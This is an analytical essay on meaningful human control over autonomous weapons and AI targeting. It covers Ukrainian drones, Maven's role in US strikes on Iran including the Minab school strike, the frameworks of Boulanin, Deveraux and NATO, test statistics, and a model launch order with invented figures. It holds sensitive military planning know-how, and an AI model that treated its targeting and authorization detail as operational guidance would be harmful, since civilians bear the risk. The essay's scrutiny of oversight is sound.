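### Drones in Ukraine

The Cipher Brief's opinion piece describes how Ukraine divides the work between people and machines. Avengers identifies targets but doesn't fire weapons. People validate the targets and decide which ones are worth the limited ammunition. The article warns that exhausted analysts could approve recommendations they can't properly evaluate, but it gives no approval rates to show that this has happened in Ukraine.

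Some Ukrainian drones have terminal guidance, software that takes over for the last part of the flight or when jamming disrupts navigation. Suppose an operator picks out a truck on the video, the software locks on at 500 meters, and the drone flies at 25 meters per second, arriving 20 seconds later (the figures are invented). The operator's approval isn't a formality, because it is specific and based on a recent look at the target. But if jamming has cut the radio link, the operator can't call off the attack when someone walks up to the truck. This problem differs from those in Gaza because it arises after the decision.

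The Octopus interceptor goes further and destroys incoming Russian drones without anyone approving each interception. Instead, people set the rules beforehand. In a mass attack, waiting for approval could let more drones through and lead to more deaths. Setting rules beforehand is also more honest than having an operator confirm dozens of interceptions a minute, because the records would make it look as if the operator had carefully judged each one, which nobody could do at that speed.

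### Iran and the school in Minab

Maven played a central role when the United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) quotes the Washington Post, which credited AI with helping US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary citing Reuters, Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes. Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, said that armed forces use such systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. The systems don't assess whether more strikes bring victory.

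On the first day, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation that relied on people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. These sources said that military records still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, that Maven included it among the recommended targets, and that some staff at US Central Command trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier wars took minutes. The Pentagon's specialists in civilian harm, whose team had lost staff, didn't assess the site before the strike.

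David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, and Bloomberg didn't report otherwise. The Pentagon hadn't published its findings by then, so Maven's exact role in the strike remains uncertain.

Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. On Bloomberg's account, however, the problem began with the record rather than the weapon. A reviewer who spent an hour on a file marked "Revolutionary Guards" would have found nothing wrong. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation. That is right, but they need something to compare it with, such as a recent photograph or a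 colleague whose job is to look for schools. The harm specialists could have supplied that second opinion, but it was easier to leave out with more than a thousand targets to strike in a day.

### A commander who decides more than an operator

Suppose the commander in the radar example studies the square for eight hours before launching the twelve munitions, which is 40 minutes for each one. An operator who approved twelve nominated targets at 20 seconds each would spend four minutes in total.

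Hours of study don't guarantee good judgment, but the commander also has more options than the operator, who can only approve or reject the target on the screen. The commander can exclude the town, shorten the mission, send four munitions instead of twelve, ask for new photographs, or cancel the attack.

One way to judge how much a person decides is to ask what would happen without them. If an operator approves every target on a list, the same attacks would happen without the operator, slightly sooner. If a commander excludes a circle around a town and the munitions reliably stay outside it, they might strike the town without the commander. So a commander who sets tight limits on an autonomous weapon may decide more than an operator who approves every target in seconds.

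The American rules require the senior review for the radar munitions but not for a weapon whose operator approves each target in seconds, and they don't cover software like Maven. There is good reason for the senior review, since nobody can correct an autonomous weapon's errors after launch, but software that recommends targets seems to need comparable scrutiny.

People can decide a great deal in advance and still decide badly, as when a commander sends the munitions over the whole square, including the town, or an officer accepts a 10% error rate for a list of people. The argument supports limits only when they are tight and the person who sets them meets the conditions for a valid authorization.

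Requiring two approvals can also make both less careful. The commander may accept a loosely drawn target list because an operator will check every name, while the operator approves the names quickly because headquarters has already vetted the list. Each can cite the other's signature, though neither has considered the people on the list.

### When the scene changes

The best objection to deciding in advance is that nobody can foresee everything. The US drone crew in Afghanistan saw that a man's son was with him and held fire until the boy left. An order written hours before would probably not have accounted for the boy. The legal duty to cancel an attack once it proves unlawful raises the same difficulty, because only someone who is watching can notice that the facts have changed.

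The size of this problem depends on how quickly the scene changes. Suppose civilians turn up beside a radar at random, once every two hours on average. The chance that some arrive between the decision and the strike is then about 0.3% if the strike comes 20 seconds later, 22% if it comes half an hour later, and 63% if it comes two hours later. In a desert where someone passes once in a thousand hours on average, the chance is only 0.2% even after two hours. The commander therefore loses very little by deciding early over a desert, but no amount of study beforehand can replace a look at the target shortly before impact over a town.

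But the 0.3% applies only if the operator looks for civilians. Someone who uses the 20 seconds to confirm that a name is on the list, or that a target is male, won't notice who has just arrived. In Minab, the school was already there when people approved the strike. A late check answers the objection only if the person checking has a current view of the scene, enough time to understand it, and the power to stop the attack.

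The radar munitions don't allow such a check, so the commander should use them over the town only for a very short time or against radars that scouts are still watching.

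## Turning the requirement into tests and orders

A rule like "only for a very short time" doesn't restrain anyone until somebody specifies the number of minutes and tests the timer. Most of the moral requirements for authorizing an attack have the same problem. For example, nobody else can see whether a commander has "considered civilians". A useful check has at least one possible result that would stop the launch. An order could require the commander to have pictures, less than half an hour old, of every inhabited place in the search area, and forbid the launch if any are missing.

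Such checks are cruder than the requirements behind them, since a commander can have recent pictures and never look at them. They are still better than a principle that never stops a bad launch, as long as they sometimes stop one.

### Three kinds of control measure

In their 2020 study for the Stockholm peace institute and the Red Cross, Boulanin and colleagues describe three kinds of measure that can partly compensate for the user not choosing the exact target, time or place.

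*Limits on the weapon* cover the type of target, the narrowness of the target profile, the area and duration of the search, the effects of each strike, and ways to shut the weapon down. Designers can also program in a list of places it must not strike, such as schools and hospitals.

*Control over the setting* means using the weapon where there are no civilians, or keeping civilians away while it is active. A navy can pick an empty stretch of sea. On land, soldiers might close a road or warn a village, although a warning would probably reach the radar crews too.

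*Control through human-machine interaction* lets people supervise the weapon and step in. Boulanin and colleagues expect supervision to remain necessary, but warn that it usually can't be the only safeguard. They cite a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke that requires one person per vehicle, one per payload, and one safety officer. If the twelve radar-hunting munitions had a radio link and one payload each, they would need 12 + 12 + 1 = 25 people. Such simple weapons probably need fewer people than that, but more than one operator with a tablet.

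Without a radio link, the third kind of measure is almost entirely missing, so the user has to rely almost entirely on limits on the weapon and the setting. Boulanin and colleagues propose that the user must have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects in the specific place where they use it, and real influence over what it does in that attack. They add that human involvement at earlier stages can't replace measures at the point of use, so a commander must still limit each launch even if the weapon's design is well tested. They don't specify how much certainty is reasonable.

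### Deveraux's employment principles

The Pentagon's directive deals mostly with how to develop and approve autonomous weapons, and much less with how to use them. Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph from the US Army War College, tries to fill this gap. The directive uses the word "appropriate" nearly two dozen times, Deveraux notes, without conveying what a commander actually has to do before a launch. The monograph proposes four principles:

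- Certification: the people who plan attacks with these weapons, or operate them, must earn a formal qualification. The course would combine classroom work with graded simulated missions, like the existing program for soldiers who direct artillery and air strikes.
- Authority: policy should specify which commanders may release which weapons. A division or joint task force might control weapons that search deep in enemy territory, while a brigade or battalion could release less controversial ones.
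- Restrictions: the Pentagon would forbid a few uses outright. For everything else, staffs would work through a checklist covering flight paths, search areas, permitted targets in each phase of the operation, and how long the weapon may run without human contact.
- Accountability: units would have to report and investigate unintended engagements, and a database of mishaps, like the one for aviation safety, would spread the lessons.

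Deveraux applies the principles to the suppression of enemy air defenses, a mission very similar to the radar example, and calls it the most straightforward use of weapons that hunt for targets. The planners at headquarters would be the certified people. They could confine the search to areas where they suspect enemy forces and to times when friendly aircraft are vulnerable. Munitions that found nothing would destroy themselves or fly back. Deveraux concedes that many strikes would go unobserved, so the unit might struggle to find out what it had hit.

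Civilians hardly come up in this scenario because Deveraux assumes that the first such weapons will stay far from them. The checklist would therefore need an entry for people near the radars before anyone used it for a square containing a town.

A bigger problem is Deveraux's claim that humans are always in control of autonomous weapons because they design them, give them missions and decide where to send them. If that is enough for control, requiring control would not rule out any launch. The four principles are more useful because a commander can fail to meet them. For example, under these principles an uncertified staff couldn't plan a launch.

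Deveraux would also accept that a commander has exercised appropriate judgment if a certified staff has planned a lawful attack. This follows a proposal by Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, who asked only that the weapon's use follow directly from a person's "deliberate" choice to make an attack that the law allows. This is clear enough, but a qualified staff can still plan badly, so the order also needs checks on the plan itself.

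### What the NATO researchers would require

A research group under NATO's Science and Technology Organization worked on the same problem from the engineering side. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, draw on its four years of work and on a draft of its final report. The two British defense researchers describe six dimensions of human control, each of which is a matter of degree:

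1. The user is free to choose among the possible courses of action.
2. The user can change the system's behavior, either in real time or by setting limits in advance.
3. The user has time to decide and act.
4. The user understands the situation.
5. The user understands the state of the system.
6. The user can predict how the system will behave and what effects it will have.

The group then drafted example requirements that a buyer could put in a contract. One requires designers to give trained users a "[sufficiently accurate]" understanding of the situation in which the system will later act without supervision. Each project has to replace the bracketed words with something measurable and choose a test for it.

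For the radar munitions, that requirement might become a test in which twenty trained commanders each plan a launch into a simulated square, with a clinic visible in the pictures. If three of them miss the clinic, the planning software fails the test and the designers have to improve it. This is a good way to make an abstract idea testable, but it leaves open the hardest decision, which is how many commanders may miss the clinic.

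According to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*, NATO released the final report on 14 January 2026. It presents 17 methods for keeping meaningful human control. These include design guidelines, ways to measure how well people understand a situation, and training for organizations, according to Nordic Defence Sector. The NATO group found no universal solution. Its "holistic bowtie model" relates methods for individual users to methods for organizations and societies, which may help planners notice when they have covered only one level. The model is too general to determine what belongs in a particular order.

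Two other works take a similarly broad view. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) treat control as shared by several people over a long period, partly in advance and partly in real time, in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*. They tried some of their methods on a search-and-rescue task with soldiers and robots, a much easier case than an attack. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) collects best practices for policymakers, developers and users.

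| | Boulanin and colleagues | Deveraux | NATO group, as Boardman and McNeish describe its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central requirement | The user is reasonably certain of the effects and can limit them | A certified staff plans a lawful attack and an authorized commander approves it | A trained user can make informed choices in time to influence the system |
| Main tool | Limits on the weapon and the setting, plus supervision | Qualifications, release authority and a planning checklist | Design requirements with a test for each |
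| If there is no radio link | Other limits have to make up for the missing supervision | Acceptable if the mission justifies it | Users set limits in advance and plan for moral and legal contingencies |
| What it leaves open | How certain is "reasonable" | How good the plan must be | Every threshold in brackets |

These proposals fit together fairly well. The NATO requirements apply mostly while engineers are designing and testing the munitions, Deveraux's apply when an army decides who may launch them, and the control measures apply when a commander writes the order. None of the proposals sets an acceptable error rate. Somebody has to choose that rate before statistics can establish whether a weapon meets it.

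### What 300 clean trials support

A doctor can prescribe a drug without being able to make it, because trials tested the same drug on similar patients and would have revealed serious side effects. Similarly, a commander is entitled to rely on an autonomous weapon only if testers have tried the same version, in conditions like those of the mission, often enough that a serious problem would probably have appeared.

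"Often enough" has a fairly precise meaning. Suppose each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small *p* this is close to e^(−*np*), which falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. So after *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

With 300 clean trials, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. A munition with a true failure rate of 1% would get through 300 trials without a failure only about 5% of the time. With 30 clean trials, the bound is almost 10%, so a perfect record in a short test is weak evidence of reliability.

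If testers see one failure, they need about 475 trials in total, rather than 300, to support a claim that the error rate is under 1%. They also have to count every failure. If they restart the count after each failure without fixing anything, even a munition with a 1% error rate will eventually produce 300 clean trials in a row.

The error rate per strike also differs from the risk for the whole mission. If each dive has a 1% chance of error, a mission of twelve dives has about an 11% chance of at least one error. Bringing that below 1% would require an error rate under about 0.08% per dive, and supporting that claim would take roughly 3,600 trials without an error.

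A commander should also ask what the trials consisted of. Three hundred correct dives at radars in an empty desert are good evidence that the munitions can find radars, but no evidence that they won't attack an airport's weather radar, because the trials didn't include one.

### Decoys, new terrain and software updates

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that the mission resembles them. Both assumptions often fail in war.

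Three hundred dives at one radar, on one range, in one week of good weather aren't really independent. If they fall into 30 groups of ten, and all ten dives in a group succeed or fail together, the testers learn about as much as they would from 30 independent dives. The bound is then close to 10% again, even though the report counts 300 dives.

New terrain can raise the share of a munition's dives that are wrong, even if the munition behaves exactly as it did in the tests, because there may be more civilian transmitters for each radar. Suppose it dives at 95% of the air-defense radars it encounters and at 1% of civilian transmitters (the figures are invented). On a test range with ten of each, it would make on average 9.5 correct dives and 0.1 wrong ones, so about 1% of its dives would be wrong. In a square with three radars and thirty civilian transmitters, it would make on average 2.85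 correct dives and 0.3 wrong ones, so almost 10% would be wrong.

Decoys are worse because the enemy chooses them. Testers can sample the signals that are common in a region, but an enemy looks for the rare signal that fools the munition and then transmits it repeatedly. A flaw that would cause one error in a thousand random encounters could then cause an error every time. More trials of the same kind don't help. The army needs a separate team that tries to deceive the munition, though even a good team can only report the tricks it thought of.

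After a software update, the old trials may no longer count. They probably still do if engineers can show that the update changed only the battery display. If it changed how the munition matches signals, the count of wrong dives restarts from zero. Boardman and McNeish recommend rapid retesting whenever engineers refine or retrain a system, and list fast reassessment in the field among the problems that need more work. This problem may become common, since Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, take it as well known that battlefield technology changes faster than armed forces can keep up.

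Good test results may also fail to persuade the people in charge. Deveraux recounts the history of the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, an American weapon that searched an area for ground targets. According to Work, it passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially as the search area or duration grew. That worry was reasonable, because a bigger area and a longer search expose a weapon to more untested situations.

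Work also lists causes of unintended engagements, including faulty design, inadequate testing, operator error, poor training, bad intelligence, misidentification, malfunction and enemy action. Range trials mostly reveal faulty design, misidentification and malfunction. The people who write the order have to deal with much of the rest.

### A model authorization

Suppose the 20 by 20 kilometer square is desert with one small town in it, and friendly aircraft will cross it for two hours. The munitions have passed the senior review and completed 300 clean trials that included civilian transmitters. The table shows what a commander's order might contain. The format is not official, and the figures are invented.

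| Entry | What the commander orders | Moral requirement | Check that could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorizer | Colonel A, by name, who may release this munition and may refuse to | A person with authority, knowledge and a real choice answers for the attack | An examiner asks Colonel A each year how the munition fails. Wrong answers suspend the authority |
| Purpose | Protect the aircraft that cross the square from 14:00 to 16:00 | Killing needs a reason that still applies | Five minutes before launch, a staff officer calls the air base. If the flight is off, so is the launch |
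| Target profile | Two named types of military radar, software version 4.2, at most twelve strikes | The munitions attack only what the commander approved | Technicians play recordings of local civilian transmitters to the sensor. If it orders a dive, nobody launches |
| Area | The square, minus a circle with a 3-kilometer radius around the town | People who aren't targets stay out of danger | Technicians simulate a position inside the circle. A munition that can still attack stays behind |
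| Time limit | All warheads disarm at 16:00 | The permission ends | Technicians run every timer the day before, with no radio signal. A late one fails |
| Expected deaths | 0.24 civilians on average, and up to 60 soldiers | Somebody considers the deaths before causing them | An analyst outside the planning team makes a separate estimate. Above 0.3 civilians, nobody launches |
| Conditions | No launch if the pictures are over 30 minutes old, civilians are crossing the desert or a ceasefire is close. A munition that loses its position disarms | The commander takes precautions and can still change course | A duty officer checks the time on the pictures and the latest reports, and can stop the launch |
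| Records | The order, pictures, settings and test report, plus a survey of every strike within three days | Investigators and relatives can find out what happened | The unit must account for all twelve munitions before it may launch again |

Colonel A's annual examination can draw on what Boulanin and colleagues report about training. Operators should know how a weapon works where it is meant to be used, what its limits are, when to trust it and how to handle unusual cases. Since skills fade without practice, a certificate from five years ago shouldn't count.

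If the town has a radius of 2 kilometers, the excluded circle extends 1 kilometer past its edge to allow for navigation errors and flying fragments. The circle covers about 28 square kilometers, or 7% of the square, so the military loses little by excluding it.

The entry for expected deaths is the hardest to fill in honestly. The staff here estimated a 0.5% chance that civilians would be near a radar when it was struck, and an average of two deaths if they were. Over twelve strikes, that gives 12 × 0.005 × 2 = 0.12 deaths. They also assumed that 1% of dives would hit something other than a radar, killing one civilian each time on average, which adds another 0.12. The total of 0.24 means about one civilian death for every four such missions, although most missions would kill no civilians.

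These numbers are less exact than they look, but they are useful because another analyst can dispute them and because they show the commander a result that "low risk" would hide. An army that launches a hundred such missions should expect to kill about 24 civilians. The commander has to decide whether protecting the aircraft justifies that risk and the deaths of up to sixty soldiers.

An order for an inhabited district would fail the check on the same form before anyone signed it. If there is a 10% chance that civilians are near a radar, and a strike with civilians present would kill five of them on average, the expected number of civilian deaths rises to about six, which is twenty times the ceiling.

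Conditions that depend on human judgment have to apply before 14:00. After that, only conditions that the munition can detect itself still work, such as the loss of its position. If refugees enter the square at 14:20, nothing in the order protects them. The commander accepts that risk by signing the order, and should be able to explain why it was small.

Some requirements don't fit in a row of the table. An examiner can test Colonel A's knowledge but not whether Colonel A cares. Only the record of past orders shows whether an officer in that post is free to refuse. If officers there have approved all two hundred requests they received, either the staff prepares requests very well or the approval is little more than a formality.

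### Secrecy

Armies have good reasons to keep test results secret. An enemy could build decoys from a list of the civilian transmitters that fool the munition. But secrecy can also hide a weak test from the people who most need to know about it, including the commander. A contractor or program office could report "under 1%" without revealing that it never tested near a town.

For this, commanders need only a short summary of the full report, covering the version tested, the number of trials and failures, the conditions, and the known ways to fool the weapon. An examiner who has a security clearance and doesn't work for the program should confirm that the summary is accurate. The public would still have to take much of this on trust, but it could at least learn how many weapons the examiner had rejected.

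### Lost radio links

Jamming can cut off human supervision of a weapon during a mission. Boardman and McNeish accept that limits set in advance may then be the only feasible form of control, and mention Devitt's advance control directives as one version of the idea. They add that such planning must account for moral and legal contingencies, which makes it more demanding than entering coordinates.

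The Pentagon's directive already requires a weapon to stop if it can neither finish within its limits nor reach an operator. Deveraux considers this an extra burden where communications are poor. The burden is fair, because a commander who wants the weapon to continue after losing its link can write the order for that case from the start, with limits tight enough for a weapon that nobody can stop.

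Losing the link also means losing evidence. This matters more if full explanations of an AI system's choices prove infeasible and policy has to rely on audits afterwards, which Deveraux thinks is possible. The model order therefore requires a survey of every strike, even if a drone has to do it days later.

### Coalition rules

An order that one army considers valid may break an ally's rules. In *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, Oktenli (2026) imagines three NATO members on one network. One requires a human to authorize each engagement, another allows autonomous attacks inside an approved area, and the third treats the same action as routine self-defense. Oktenli notes that NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI don't determine whose rule applies. If something goes wrong, the blame could fall on the state that owned the weapon, the state whose sensors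 found the target, or the commander who configured the network.

Oktenli proposes that each state declare its threshold in machine-readable form. The shared system would then apply the strictest threshold, record which one it used, and let allies rehearse their disagreements in exercises. The record is a particularly good idea because it would show afterwards whether an ally's rule had any effect.

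Defaulting to the strictest rule could endanger a ship under missile attack if one ally requires human approval for each shot. Allies should therefore agree beforehand on exceptions for defense, and require a written reason for any other departure from the strictest rule.

Oktenli doubts that the chain of command solves the problem, because machine-speed attacks leave a commander no time to decide. That is true during the attack, but somebody still decides to switch the network on, and a model order like the one above could name that person and the rule they are applying.

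### Cost and speed

If a munition costs $50,000 (an invented price) and every trial destroys one, 300 trials cost $15 million and 3,600 cost $180 million. Testers can save most of this by carrying the sensor past radars and civilian transmitters on a reusable aircraft and recording when the munition would have dived. Simulations are even cheaper, but they include only the unexpected situations that somebody programmed.

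These costs favor simple weapons with narrow uses. Testing a weapon that hunts radars in the desert is affordable, but testing one meant to recognize every kind of military vehicle in every kind of city may not be. An army that can't afford the city tests can still buy the weapon, but its commanders wouldn't be entitled to rely on it in cities.

Preparing the order also takes time, and enemy radars may leave the square in the meantime. But an authorization for an area depends more on where the civilians are than on where the radars are, so it can remain valid when a radar moves. Staff can also do much of the work in advance, including Colonel A's examination, the target profile and most of the technical checks. The entries for the area, the expected deaths and the latest pictures depend on the day's events. If staff can't complete those entries in time, they don't know enough about the square,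 and shortening the form wouldn't help.

### When the form replaces thought

A tired staff can copy yesterday's answers into today's order, completing every entry without thinking about the clinic that opened last week. A long form with a signature at the bottom could easily produce what Boardman and McNeish call "nominal human control", in which an organization includes people mainly to satisfy a policy, although they have little or no influence over the result. Such people may serve only as a "moral crumple zone", which absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

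Trainers could detect the problem by giving commanders ten practice orders, three of them with a serious fault, such as old pictures or a school inside the search area. A commander who signs all ten isn't reading them. Trainers should vary the faults, because people soon learn to look only for those they have seen before.

The form could also require the authorizer to write two or three sentences on what is most likely to go wrong and why the launch is still justified, which leaves room for doubts that nobody listed. Authorizers could still copy their answers, but copying is much easier to spot in written sentences than in a column of ticks.

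Some risk remains, which is a reason to keep the form short. A form is still worth having, because a commander in a hurry may forget the clinic even more easily without one.

### The case for flexible standards

Many officers would object to fixed limits more than to forms. Deveraux makes their case well, arguing that broad restrictions don't account for the situation a unit faces. If only the secretary of war or a regional commander could release these weapons, a tactical tool would become a strategic one that hardly anyone could use in time. Limiting the weapons to easily recognized targets, such as air-defense systems and tracked vehicles, would address the most pressing international concerns but make the weapons less useful. Work adds that requiring direct human control over every part of an attack would burden people who are already fighting.

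Deveraux also argues that the necessary level of certainty varies. A planned strike where civilians may die requires a high level, while a unit about to lose its position can accept a lower one.

Boardman and McNeish cite Kwik's *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022) for the common complaint that meaningful human control is too ambiguous a concept. An officer could reasonably add that attaching a precise number to an ambiguous concept only makes it look rigorous.

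Much of this is right, but a rule can strictly require a limit and still leave its value flexible. The model order requires the commander to choose a time limit, write it down and let somebody check it, but it doesn't set the same limit for every weapon and place. Another commander with a different mission could choose forty minutes, six munitions and a larger circle around the town.

A few limits should still be fixed, because a commander under pressure is badly placed to reconsider them. The warheads must disarm on time, the software must be the version testers approved, and somebody must have looked for civilians. It also makes sense to begin with the targets for which there is good evidence and add others as tests justify them. Restricting a weapon to radars for its first years may leave some of its capability unused, but the restriction can end when the evidence improves.

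When soldiers are about to die, an attack that would save them has a greater military advantage, so humanitarian law may permit more civilian harm. But the emergency doesn't lower the munition's error rate or the number of people in the clinic, and the duty to do what is feasible to verify the target still applies. If Colonel A decides that saving a trapped company justifies an expected two civilian deaths rather than 0.3, the order should record the figure of two and name Colonel A as the person who made that decision.
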